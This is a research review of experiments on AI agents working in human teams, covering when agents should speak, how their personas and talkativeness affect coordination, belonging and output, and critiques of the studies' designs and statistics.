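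The comparisons with no AI are less conclusive. The estimated gaps were about 1.5 standard deviations in each direction, which would be very large in most research on teams, but six groups were too few to rule out chance. Fiona may have helped, Ava may have done harm, or both may be true. The p-values of .070 do not show that the agents made no difference.

Ava also raised workload compared with Fiona (p = .011) and with no AI (p = .013). This analysis used 72 answers, four from each session. It accounted for lasting differences between groups but apparently not for the fact that people in the same session shared a puzzle and an agent, so the workload result is probably less certain than it looks.

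The two agents also differed in several ways. Ava offered unrequested ideas and answered typed questions, so the extra workload could have come from the chat instead of the ideas. Testing one version of Ava with only the ideas and another with only the chat would show which caused it.

### Credit without better coordination

In the survey, members rated their group's coordination about equally highly in all three conditions (p = .812), but they credited Ava's recommendations with improving coordination far more than Fiona's (p = .002). In interviews, all six groups said that Fiona had little effect on their performance, and nobody credited it with their higher scores. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that Ava's ideas were easy to notice, while Fiona's reminders and summaries blended into the discussion.

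People may also have counted working together on Ava's latest idea as coordination. In three groups, members did this instead of dividing up the sub-puzzles. It could easily feel like good teamwork, but the groups lost the advantage of having four people and two screens.

Fiona sometimes influenced people more than they noticed. The two groups that worked with Fiona in their first session treated its advice almost as rules, switching screens after short intervals and splitting up the puzzle elements. They often kept doing so in later sessions without Fiona, much as the drone crew seemed to pick up habits from its expert pilot. Some of Fiona's benefit could therefore have carried over to the other conditions, which would make its measured effect too small.

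### Messages at the wrong moment

Fourteen of the 24 participants said Ava's messages disrupted the flow of their work. One recalled that Ava would "come out of nowhere" with a suggestion while the group was busy, and the group's reaction was "not right now." Six participants also found Fiona disruptive. Fiona was easier to ignore, though, and 20 participants said they forgot about it or ignored it as time ran short.

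Some messages drew attention to a wrong idea. Ava's first idea impressed one participant so much that he began paying more attention to Ava than to his teammates. When a teammate then solved the same sub-puzzle in a simpler way, the participant lost trust in Ava altogether. His group seems to have been working on Puzzle 1, in which case Ava's idea was the binary number and the simpler solution was probably to press the buttons in the order shown. The Puzzle Master's wrong clues diverted teams in much the same way.

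Other messages came after the group had moved on. In one group, several of Ava's ideas repeated information that members had already used to solve an earlier sub-puzzle. Fiona's summaries were late by design, since each covered the previous three minutes. One participant said that by the time a summary appeared, "I already knew which parts I should work on." Everyone in the room had also heard the discussion, so a summary might be more useful to someone who had just joined or to a team working remotely.

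The same timer sometimes worked well, but only by luck, because neither agent could detect when a group was stuck. Nine participants valued Ava's ideas most when their group had stalled, and one remembered an idea appearing just as the group was getting nowhere.

Unlike direct tests of timing, the interviews can't fully separate bad timing from bad content. A vague suggestion is unwelcome at any time, and people may remember it as badly timed because it didn't help.

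### Private conversations with a fifth member

Participants typed 67 questions to Ava, mostly about particular parts of a puzzle. Half the groups asked something before Ava's first idea arrived. The chat was good at routine tasks such as decoding Morse code, converting numbers to letters and remembering details. Participants pressed the buttons for following up on Ava's own ideas only twice in the whole study.

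Asking for help also had drawbacks, because typing a question took time and the rest of the group often didn't know that someone had asked one. One participant described people consulting Ava separately until somebody said, "oh wait, what did Ava say?" Seven participants admitted that using the AI made them less involved with the group. An agent that speaks only when asked can still divide a group's attention, at least when people type their questions silently.

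### How reliance changed

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe three patterns of reliance on Ava. Groups 2 and 3 relied on its hints throughout the session and later said they should have used it more thoughtfully. Groups 5 and 6 began by testing Ava with questions, grew frustrated with badly timed or repetitive messages, and turned back to one another. Groups 1 and 4 treated its early suggestions as breakthroughs, then began to wait for more and talk less among themselves. They were disappointed when Ava's reasoning failed.

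These patterns match the order of the sessions exactly. Groups 2 and 3 had Ava first, groups 5 and 6 had it second, and groups 1 and 4 had it last. If order made no difference, the six groups would fall into these particular pairs by chance once in 15 times, so the match is only weak evidence that order mattered. Groups without a routine of their own may be readier to follow an agent, but that doesn't explain why the groups that had Ava last became so dependent on it. The timing of the interviews may also have played a part. They took place after all three sessions, so groups 2 and 3 had done two more puzzles since working with Ava, while groups 1 and 4 had only just finished with it.

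Distrust could also carry over from one agent to another. After a bad session with Ava, one participant discouraged teammates from looking at Fiona's messages.

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Supporting Mediators in Human–Agent Collaboration*, Mukhopadhyay and Luther (2026) note that groups sometimes treated the agent as an authority and at other times ignored it. They conclude that the groups lacked a stable shared mental model of what the agent could do. They recommend that agents communicate their limits and uncertainty, help when a group stalls and hold back when it is coordinating well. Stating the limits is probably not enough, because some members trusted Ava completely even though the researchers had told every group that it didn't have the solution.

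### Koala joins a brainstorm

Participants in an earlier IBM study also complained about an agent that spoke too much. In *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) added an agent called Koala to Slack. Six groups of three colleagues brainstormed for three minutes at a time on topics such as giveaways for a customer conference. They worked first without AI, then with a reactive Koala that answered only when someone addressed it, and finally with a proactive one.

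The proactive Koala was triggered by messages instead of a timer. Each time a person posted one, the language model drafted a reply and scored its value to the group from 0 to 100, and Koala posted the reply if the score was high enough. The model was bad at identifying whom a message was for, so the researchers added rules that made Koala reply when a message named it and usually stay quiet when a message named somebody else.

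This method gives the agent more chances to speak when people are typing a lot, which is probably when they need it least. A group that got stuck and stopped typing would hear nothing from the agent. Ava's timer would have reached such a group, but it would also have interrupted a busy one.

Koala produced 73 percent of the ideas in the sessions with AI, but only a third of those that groups chose as their best. Houde and colleagues present both figures as signs of its value, but the figures also mean that groups were much less likely to choose one of Koala's ideas than one of their own. In a companion analysis of these sessions by Muller, Houde and colleagues (2024), groups were more likely to pick ideas that both a person and Koala had shaped, so the best use of an agent may be to develop ideas with people.

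Of the 18 participants, 13 liked the reactive version of Koala best, and none preferred to work without Koala. They found the proactive version distracting and hard to keep up with. One compared it to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others to participate." Participants always used the proactive version last, so fatigue or the order could have affected these opinions. The short sessions also left little time to read long messages.

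### Who controls the agent?

Some participants tried to manage Koala by sending it messages such as "koala - leave the rest to us, ok?" The researchers then built Koala II, with a newer model, better instructions and a control panel. Anyone in the group could use the panel to switch Koala between proactive and reactive behavior, raise or lower the score a reply needed before Koala posted it, move replies into side threads and shorten long messages.

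Fourteen of the original participants tried Koala II nine months later. They rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, and no group switched to the reactive version. The new model and instructions may have done more than the controls to make people accept a proactive agent, since participants had already found Koala II quieter and more relevant in their first brainstorm, before they saw the control panel. To test this, researchers would have to give some groups the same agent without the panel.

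The controls also caused problems. Three groups moved Koala's replies into threads to reduce distraction, then found that checking the threads took them away from the discussion. The threshold setting confused some people because "high" meant Koala would speak less.

Only one person independently changed a setting. That person consulted the others first but still worried that the change was intrusive, although a teammate didn't mind. Participants in the study suggested letting an administrator control the settings, as with an office thermostat, or voting on changes. A vote seems too slow for a three-minute brainstorm or a 20-minute puzzle. A pause button that anyone can press would be simpler. Participants in the escape-room study also asked for controls over when the agent spoke.

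Managing an agent by talking to it can be awkward when it speaks aloud. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), 18 pairs held discussions with a speaking agent. When the agent was present for the whole conversation and the pairs had no controls, they had to tell it to wait with remarks such as "Hold up, Lisa." How polite and helpful the agent seemed affected how much they did this. When the agent stayed in the background until invited, pairs often came up with their own ideas first, and the agent then reworked them. Starting with its own ideas might have helped one of the IBM groups, which began by asking Koala for answers and then spent most of its time narrowing down Koala's list.

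## Language-model teammates in advertising work and group discussion

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had people make advertisements with a language model. The model had nearly the same controls as a human colleague, whereas the escape-room agents and Koala could only talk. Ju and Aral revised their analysis in October 2026, so older accounts give different numbers. For example, UNU's *When Your Teammate Is a Bot* reports that people sent 137 percent more messages with an AI partner, while the revised figure is 56 percent.

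### An agent that can edit the ad

In October 2024, 2,310 people in the United States had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. Ju and Aral randomly paired each person with another participant or with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The partners shared a chat window and a workspace containing the ad's headline, main text, description and image. The analysis excludes pairs in which one person dropped out and covers 1,258 people with an AI partner and 976 with a human partner.

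Every ten seconds, the platform prompted the model to choose whether to send a message, rewrite any part of the text, pick a stock image, generate a new image or wait. Each prompt included the task, the chat so far, the current ad and a screenshot of the image. The model could change a headline without anyone's approval, but only a human could submit the finished ad.

Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. Afterward, 94.5 percent of those with an AI partner identified it correctly, compared with 57.4 percent of those with a human partner. Part of the gap arises because Ju and Aral counted neutral answers, at the midpoint of a seven-point scale, as guesses that the partner was an AI.

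The next table shows how the two kinds of team worked. The figures for messages and direct edits are approximate because they come from the published differences between the groups.

| Measure | Two humans | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ads submitted per human | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Ads submitted per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Messages sent by each human | 22 | 35 |
| Share of those messages about the task | 37% | 46% |
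| Share that were social or emotional | 56% | 46% |
| Direct text edits by each human | 1,410 | 380 |
| Share of text written by the partner | 50% | 58% |

People with an AI partner gave more instructions, such as requests for a picture of a professional at a desk. Human pairs apologized for coffee breaks and debated whether blue or green would look better.

The humans may have sent extra messages because the agent wrote so often, which would probably draw more replies from anyone. The dataset contains 182,607 messages, far more than the humans can have sent at these rates. The remainder works out to about 90 per session from the agent, or roughly one every 26 seconds.

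The delegation figures should also be read with care. In human pairs, the average has to be 50 percent, because whatever one person didn't write, the other did. In human-AI pairs, the researchers attributed any sudden insertion of more than ten characters to the agent, so text a participant pasted in would count as the agent's work. The 73 percent drop in direct edits is better evidence that people handed over much of the writing.

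### More ads per person, fewer per team

The best-known result is that people with an AI partner submitted 50 percent more ads each than people with a human partner. Human-AI pairs submitted fewer ads in total than human pairs, but their per-person figure is higher because a human pair's output is divided by two, while a human-AI pair's is credited to one person.

Counting this way is reasonable for an employer who pays the humans. But the platform also slowed human pairs down. They shared one workspace, so they could finish only one ad at a time, and both had to confirm each submission, whereas someone with an AI partner could submit alone. Some of the 50 percent probably comes from these rules.

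The experiment also had no condition in which people worked alone, as Ju and Aral acknowledge. If a person working alone would also have made 5.8 ads, the agent added nothing to output. The experiment does show that teams of two people made about a third more ads than teams of one person and an AI agent.

### Better text, weaker images and the same clicks

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads by human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher on text and 0.14 points lower on images. Raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either kind.

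The text result may partly reflect unfinished ads. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging," and human pairs completed the headline, main text and description less often than human-AI pairs, by 15 to 17 percentage points. If missing text lowered an ad's rating by two points on average, a 16-percentage-point gap in completion would produce a difference of 0.32 points, which is the entire effect. The true penalty might be much smaller. Comparing only complete ads would show whether missing text explains the result.

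The text of the human-AI teams' ads was also more uniform. That isn't surprising, since the same model helped write all of them, but blank fields could also have made the human pairs' ads look more varied.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X in early 2025. The ads appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in the share of people who clicked, the cost per click or how long people spent reading the report. The results are compatible with human-AI ads drawing anywhere from about 6 percent fewer clicks to about 4 percent more.

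Ju and Aral argue that AI produced a real gain despite this overall tie. Ads with better-rated text got more clicks, and human-AI teams wrote better-rated text, so they estimate that AI's effect on the text raised the click rate by about 1 percent, or roughly one extra click for every 65,000 times an ad appears. They also suggest that weaker images offset the stronger text, but image ratings had almost no relationship with how often people clicked, so this doesn't explain the tie in clicks. The estimated gain also assumes that better text caused the extra clicks, but text quality wasn't assigned at random.

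Results for conversation style are similarly mixed. Human pairs with a larger share of social and emotional messages made more ads, while human-AI pairs with a larger share of messages about the task had higher ratings for both text and images. Ju and Aral also report that task-focused talk made human-AI teams more productive, but their coefficients imply a difference of only about half an ad between someone who never discussed the task and someone who discussed nothing else. These are all correlations, and a person who knows how to make a good ad may also give clearer instructions.

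### AI as a tool at Procter & Gamble

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who led the Super Mario Party study, also led a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026). In one-day virtual workshops, 791 of the company's professionals developed ideas for real products, packaging and marketing. They worked alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Experts scored the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

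The following scores show how far each group's average was above that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that individuals with AI did at least as well as pairs without it and produced more balanced proposals. Without AI, research specialists leaned toward technical ideas and commercial specialists toward commercial ones, but this difference shrank with AI.

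Pairs with AI scored only 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, and the difference was not significant (p = .242). Adding a human partner for someone who already had AI made almost no difference to average quality. The experiment gives good evidence that AI helps someone working alone, but only weak evidence that it improves an existing team's work. People with AI also received an hour of training in prompting, so the benefit comes from the tool and the training together.

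### Why access to a tool is different

Despite the paper's title, the chatbot at Procter & Gamble was a tool in O'Neill's sense. It responded only to prompts and couldn't interrupt a discussion or change a proposal by itself. In a pair, one person shared a screen and the two decided together what to ask and which answers to use. The researchers randomly assigned only access to the chatbot, so the results depend on whether and how people chose to use it.

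An AI team member is harder to ignore than a tool that waits for prompts. Ju and Aral's agent rewrote the shared text and sent messages even when no one had asked it to. This could save its partner from having to think of a prompt, but the agent could also overwrite a sentence the partner liked.

The experiments also differ in what they compare. The Procter & Gamble experiment shows what happens when people gain AI and keep their human partner, whereas in the advertising experiment the AI replaced that partner. The Procter & Gamble results are therefore more relevant to a company deciding whether to buy chatbot licenses for its existing teams, while a company considering smaller teams also needs evidence on replacing people with AI.

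Neither experiment provides much evidence about relationships between people. The advertising teams with an AI had only one human each. Procter & Gamble's staff reported more enthusiasm and less frustration after working with AI, but they were describing their own emotions, which can improve without bringing them closer to their colleagues.

### The member who talks the most

Studies of group discussion can measure those ties because their teams usually include two humans. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) put 179 students into 37 teams of three humans and 37 teams of two humans and a GPT-4 agent. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or in a frozen wilderness.

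The researchers had told the agent to write short, natural replies, but its messages averaged about 31 words, compared with eight or nine for the students. (The paper's table lists the 31 under the wrong group, but the text and statistical tests make sense only if the agent wrote the longer messages.) The agent also used more words associated with leadership and formal reasoning, and said "we" more than twice as often as the students did.

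Choi's team also used Group Communication Analysis, which compares the meaning of each message with that of earlier ones to estimate how much new information members add, how much they repeat themselves and how much others respond to them. The agent led the discussion partly by repeating itself. It scored 0.24 on similarity to its own earlier messages, three times as high as its student teammates. It scored 0.45 on new information, compared with 0.58 for the students.

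Students who worked with the agent used more social language than students in all-human teams. Choi and colleagues infer that the students working with the agent took on more social roles, perhaps leaving the planning to the AI. This is doubtful because the measure is the percentage of social words in each message, so a reply of just "thanks" can score 100. The statistical test also appears to treat about 2,650 messages as independent, although they came from only 216 speakers, including the agents.

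Other findings suggest that the students' habits changed little. They were no less responsive overall and used "we" about as often as students in all-human teams, even though Riedl and colleagues found that teams can pick up an assistant's words.

### Less belonging

In 2026, several of the same researchers, led by Nia Nixon, reported a worse result in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. Graffius (2026) describes the design in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Sixteen teams had two undergraduates and an agent called Clever Lamarr, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and 17 teams had three undergraduates. Each team spent 18 minutes discussing by text a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue.

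The AI talked the most but added the least new information. Students who worked with it responded less to each other and reported lower belonging and status than students in all-human teams. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the conversation.

These findings fit with the earlier study if students respond as often as before but direct more of their replies to the AI, which would reduce responsiveness between the humans without changing the overall level. A related analysis, *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), found that people rarely endorsed an AI teammate's contributions, although the AI often endorsed theirs, so people can evidently talk to an AI without accepting it as a colleague.

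Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, points out that the teams with an AI had one fewer human. This is a serious problem for the results on belonging, because a student in a mixed team had only one human teammate to feel valued by, instead of two. Nixon's group used per-student measures, but these don't correct for the missing teammate.

Cause and effect could also be reversed in the link between dominance and feeling undervalued. If two students have little to say to each other, the agent will fill the silence and take a larger share of the conversation. Graffius notes that nobody manipulated how much the AI talked, but writes that its dominance *reduced* responsiveness and belonging, a causal claim the design can't support.

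Some related studies found no such displacement. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), students sent about as many messages with an AI in the group as without one, and the humans shared the conversation about equally in all conditions. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that people's posts became more varied when AI agents took part, with average similarity falling from 0.40 to about 0.30. Participants did not consistently report a worse experience. An agent can therefore make jointly written ads more alike and still prompt people to say more varied things themselves.

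### Undisclosed supporters and contrarians

*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), the largest discussion study, varied the agent's persona. It analyzed 905 people in three-member groups that included no AI, one AI or two. Each group spent ten minutes discussing a survival ranking, an ethical dilemma or a creative writing task. Participants and agents appeared under the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob, and the researchers did not tell participants beforehand that AI might be involved.

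*Supportive* agents encouraged others and tried to build consensus, while *contrarian* agents questioned and challenged them. Afterward, participants rated their psychological safety, meaning the belief that they could admit a mistake or propose an untested idea without suffering for it. Other people rated the quality of the discussion.

Contrarian agents lowered psychological safety and discussion quality. Supportive agents improved discussion quality but did not change psychological safety. People were poor at identifying the AI members, and the personas' effects remained after Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well people could do so.

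Random assignment makes this good evidence that an agent's persona matters, but weaker evidence that AI members affect a group differently from human ones. No human was told to be contrarian, and a person who challenged everyone for ten minutes would probably make the others wary too. If raters judged whole transcripts, a supportive agent could also have raised the quality score through its own messages, without improving what the humans wrote.

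Participants detected AI poorly in these discussions, whereas nearly everyone in the advertising experiment recognized it. Participants in that experiment had 40 minutes and saw whole blocks of text appear at once in their shared workspace, while a brief chat gives fewer clues. People may also suspect AI so readily that their guesses are not very informative. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, 61 percent of those in discussions without AI thought that someone was an AI, compared with about 65 percent when agents were present.

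Disclosure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested ways to help junior members disagree with senior ones. When an AI passed on the juniors' views for them, their average psychological safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17. Some seniors disregarded the messages because an AI had sent them, so the juniors gained very little from having it speak for them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

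When the AI offered counterarguments of its own, the juniors' average was 4.08, close to their average without the AI. So an AI can disagree with a group without making the less powerful members feel much less safe. Yan's contrarian agents challenged whoever was present, including people who may already have been unsure of themselves.

### Do gains in output come with weaker ties?

None of these studies shows that language-model agents make the same teams both more productive and lonelier. The advertising experiment measured output, but its AI teams had no ties between humans. According to Graffius, the study of belonging lacked strong measures of decision quality, so it can't show whether the students made a better decision even though they felt less valued.

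The study of undisclosed agents comes closest to testing for a tradeoff between discussion quality and psychological safety, because it measured both in the same groups. Contrarian agents made both worse, and supportive agents improved discussion quality without reducing psychological safety, so the study found no tradeoff.

In the 2021 NeoCITIES experiment, which used older agents, mixed teams scored higher than all-human teams, but their human members felt less shared understanding. The agents' speed may have raised the scores, while their silence weakened the sense of understanding. If so, a designer could keep the higher scores without the weaker understanding.

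Among Ju and Aral's human pairs, those who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages tended to submit more ads. This also gives some reason to doubt that sociability wastes time, although the pairs may have been friendlier because they were working well together.

### Model, persona or volume

Persona is the best-supported explanation for the differing results, since Yan's group varied it directly. Ju and Aral also studied it in *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025). According to WBOC's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?*, they gave agents high or low levels of traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, and concluded that the best choice depended on the human partner. But their study also paired one human with one agent, so it did not test larger teams, where a personality that suits one member might irritate another.

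The effect of a persona may also change over time. A ten-minute discussion can't show whether people get used to a contrarian agent or tire of a supportive one. Longer studies are better suited to that question. *Out of sync* (2026), for example, covers five weeks with an AI teammate built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

How much an agent talks is a plausible cause of lower belonging, but the evidence is only correlational. Shortening each message may not be enough, since Clever Lamarr was limited to 50 tokens per message (about 35 to 40 words) and still talked more than anyone else. A better experiment would limit the agent's share of the conversation. It could compare agents that speak freely with agents that send at most one message for every four from the humans, using the same model and persona for all. Ava, the peer in the escape room, spoke unasked only every few minutes and still raised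 people's workload, so a quiet agent would also need something useful to say.

The effect of the choice of model is the least clear. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were both wordy and repetitive, but Nixon's group studied both in similar short text discussions, so the setup could be the cause. None of these discussion studies compared a weak model with a strong one under the same instructions. Newer models can write more useful messages but may still not detect when someone has stopped contributing.

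*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a test in which four colleagues have to choose a restaurant, and one of them has a severe shellfish allergy. Another knows that shellfish contaminated one restaurant's kitchen the night before, but he goes quiet after someone corrects a small mistake of his in front of everyone. He will share the news only if the AI addresses the correction and makes it safe for him to speak. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had two tries and failed, so the group could have booked the restaurant that was dangerous for their colleague. The test is a single case with scripted human lines and can't show how often the model would fail with real people.

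## Experiments on when a machine should interrupt

The escape-room agents spoke on a timer. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI coach of the same name that instead watches a team, infers each member's plan and interrupts when those plans look likely to lower the team's score. Its method comes from *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023), which tested it only on simulated teams.

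### How Socratic infers a plan

The coach supports two computer tasks. In *Movers*, Alice and Rob carry three heavy boxes to a truck. They have to lift each box together, but each sees only part of the map and they can't communicate. If Alice waits at one box while Rob waits at another, they can't lift either. In *Flood*, a police car and a fire truck have 30 steps to save seven people: one at a city hall, two at a campsite and four at a mall. Either vehicle can save the people at the city hall or the campsite on its own, but both have to repair a bridge before anyone can reach the mall.

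Socratic treats a plan as a destination, such as the box someone will pick up next. The researchers had 40 participants do each task four times with a robot teammate and mark where they were heading. From these recordings, the software learned how likely a person with a given destination is to make each move, and how likely people are to change their minds.

During a new round, the coach sees everyone's moves but not their destinations, so it uses Bayes' rule to infer the destinations from the moves. Suppose Alice is equally likely to be heading for box 1 or box 2, and she steps left. If people in her position step left 80 percent of the time when going to box 1 and 20 percent of the time when going to box 2, the probability that she wants box 1 rises to 80 percent. After a second step left with the same percentages, it rises to about 94 percent. The actual calculation also allows for people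 changing their minds.

Next, the coach estimates the team's final score under the plans it has inferred and under the best combination of plans. It interrupts if

expected score with the best plans − expected score with the current plans > c + δ

Here c is the penalty for interrupting, and δ is an extra margin that prevents interruptions over small or doubtful gains. In Movers, where the team loses one point per step, c is 1 and δ is 5. If the coach expects 80 points from the current plans and 90 from sending both teammates to box 2, it interrupts because the gain of 10 is more than c + δ, which is 6. With a gain of 5, it stays silent. In Flood, where the score is the number of people saved, the researchers set c to 0 and δ to 0.1, reasoning that a rescue justifies a small delay.

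The rule applies when teammates' plans would hurt the team's performance, whether or not the plans differ. For example, two teammates in Flood may be right to head for different places.

When the coach interrupts, the task stops and a speech bubble shows a recommended destination. The participant has to click "Confirm" to continue but doesn't have to follow the advice. The rest of the time, the bubble reads "Keep up the good work."

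### Sixty people, each with a robot

Sixty people tested the coach, 30 with it and 30 without. Each did three test rounds of both tasks.

| Measure | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the coach | 78.6 | 5.3 |
| Average score with the coach | 90.8 | 6.1 |
| Average number of interruptions | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Average rating of the coach (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.28 |

The Movers scores include a one-point penalty for each interruption, but coached teams still needed the equivalent of only about 59 steps, compared with 71 for the other teams. Their scores also varied much less (a standard deviation of 8.4, against 21.7), so the coach may mainly have prevented very bad rounds.

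The evidence for a gain is stronger in Movers than in Flood. Seo and colleagues report p-values below .001 for Movers and below .01 for Flood, but these are consistent with an analysis that treats each person's three rounds as if three different people had played them. Based on the published averages and spreads, counting each person once could raise the p-values to about .007 and .06.

Participants' ratings were mostly positive, except for the timeliness of the advice in Flood, where positive answers did not outnumber negative ones. One participant recalled a suggestion that came "a bit late, causing me to waste a few moves."

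The paper's subtitle mentions enhancing human teamwork, but every team consisted of one human and one robot. The experiment also can't show that the coach timed its advice well, because the control group got no advice. The coach could see the whole map, so its suggestions could have helped at almost any time. A third group that received similar suggestions at random moments would show how much the timing mattered.

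### When waiting beats speaking

Socratic's calculation is one version of a general rule that a machine should interrupt when the probability of a problem, multiplied by the loss an interruption would avoid, is greater than the harm of interrupting. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to 1999 work by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz on weighing the value of acting against the harm of an interruption.

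The rule shows whether interrupting now is better than staying silent, but interrupting later might be better still. In this invented example, a coach suspects that two members of a five-person rescue team are driving to the same site by mistake. A message to everyone stops each person for a minute, so it takes five minutes of working time in total. The table shows what happens if the evidence keeps supporting the coach's suspicion.

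| Minute | Probability of a mistake | Time saved if it is a mistake | Expected saving | Expected gain after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20 min | 6.0 min | 1.0 min |
| 1 | 60% | 16 min | 9.6 min | 4.6 min |
| 2 | 90% | 8 min | 7.2 min | 2.2 min |
| 3 | 100% | 3 min | 3.0 min | −2.0 min |

The rule already allows an interruption at minute 0, but the coach should wait. Suppose there is an even chance that the drivers separate within a minute, in which case the coach can stay silent and nobody loses any time. Otherwise, the probability of a mistake rises to 60 percent and an interruption gains 4.6 minutes. Waiting therefore gains 2.3 minutes on average, compared with 1 minute for speaking at once.

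The coach should speak at minute 1. Waiting another minute would gain 2.2 minutes two times out of three, or about 1.5 on average, much less than the 4.6 gained by speaking at minute 1. By minute 3 no uncertainty remains, but the drivers have nearly arrived and an interruption takes more time than it saves.

Socratic compares interrupting now with not interrupting, so it doesn't directly calculate the value of waiting. The margin δ may partly make up for this by holding back early, doubtful interruptions. The researchers chose δ by testing different values on simulated teams.

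### Language models speak too early

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models can find the right moment to add a message to a group chat. They had 35 groups of two to four people discuss a research question or plan a trip or event. Afterward, the participants wrote 384 messages containing facts that could have helped, such as a price or a clarification. Group members then marked where in the transcript each message should have appeared.

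Members usually agreed on a range of acceptable moments but not on the best one. For 77 percent of the messages, at least one point in the conversation was acceptable to everyone, but all members chose the same ideal point for only 30 percent. For example, a suggestion about snacks fitted both when the group first mentioned food and when it returned to the subject much later.

The researchers then showed the conversations to 15 models one turn at a time. At each turn, a model had to decide whether to post a given message without seeing what came next. The models matched at least one member's ideal point only 19 percent of the time. 46 percent of their messages came before any member would have found them acceptable, and 1 percent came too late. Models that could read the whole conversation before deciding matched an ideal point 58 percent of the time, so they can recognize a good moment in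 hindsight but often fail to anticipate it.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. About 93 percent of their justifications for posting were that the message was relevant at that point, and only 0.14 percent explicitly mentioned the option of waiting.

Outsiders given the same task matched an ideal point 23.7 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that people do better than models, but the outsiders made only 192 placements, so the gap could be due to chance. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 32.8 percent. The messages never appeared in the live conversations, so the benchmark measures when people would have welcomed a message, not whether it would have helped them.

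### Unasked and requested help

Experiments that compare proactive with reactive help rarely change only the timing. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers each used three versions of an AI assistant. One version responded only when the programmer wrote a prompt or a code comment. Another, called CodeGhost, also offered help unasked. The full version, Codellaborator, added a cursor that showed where the AI was working and let people attach conversations to particular lines of code.

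Both proactive versions were designed to interrupt at *task boundaries*, which are natural breaks between steps, such as when a programmer finishes a function. People understood CodeGhost's responses faster than those of the version that waited for prompts. But CodeGhost disrupted their work, and they found it harder to keep track of what the AI was doing. Codellaborator's visible cursor and local conversations reduced these problems. Some participants worried that they no longer understood their own code well enough to maintain it.

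The reactive assistant and CodeGhost differed in more than timing. An assistant that speaks first also chooses the subject and probably speaks more often. CodeGhost and Codellaborator used the same approach to timing, so the difference in their results more likely comes from what programmers could see and where they could talk to the AI. The study doesn't show that task boundaries are better moments to interrupt, because no version deliberately interrupted people in the middle of a step.

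A study of 81 learners in Munich has the same limitation. *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), a summary by the Technical University of Munich, reports that participants watched a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem with an AI mentor. The reactive mentor waited for questions. The proactive one offered short prompts at natural breaks, such as the start of a new chapter, unless the learner had recently interacted with it.

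Learners exchanged an average of 10.5 messages with the proactive mentor and 2.9 with the reactive one. Eight percent never interacted with the proactive mentor, compared with 32 percent for the reactive one. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned, and those with the proactive mentor felt they had less choice and control. The mentors differed in timing, content and frequency, so any of these could explain the extra conversation. A mentor that keeps starting conversations also raises the message count almost automatically.

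*Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes a better design for separating some of these differences, using three AI tutors. The first learns about a student's work only through chat. The second can also look at the student's paper when asked for help, and the third can look at any time and speak first. Comparing the second and third shows what speaking first adds when both tutors can see the work. This comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the tutor that speaks first may also say more.

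In *Can providing feedback on gaze and mental-effort synchrony improve pair programming performance?*, Golrang and Sharma (2026) studied pairs of human programmers. Their software tracked the programmers' eyes to estimate whether they were looking at the same code and working equally hard. In an experiment with 120 pairs, it gave feedback when these measures crossed a threshold. In another with 26 pairs, it forecast problems 30 seconds ahead and gave feedback to try to prevent them. Pairs fixed more bugs with either kind of feedback than with none.

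Golrang and Sharma conclude that forecasting improves performance further, but no experiment directly compared the two approaches. The forecasting system had an extra tool, GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, which it used more than any other form of help. Its advantage could therefore come from better help rather than earlier help.

### Who controls the timing?

People can also decide in advance when a machine should step in. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, tested this with 66 people who solved puzzles by sliding cars out of the way of a red car. One group could press a button for help. Another set a timer before each puzzle, and the software took over whenever they were idle for that long. A third got no help. Each puzzle started with a budget of three dollars, which fell by one cent per second and by five cents for each move the software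 made.

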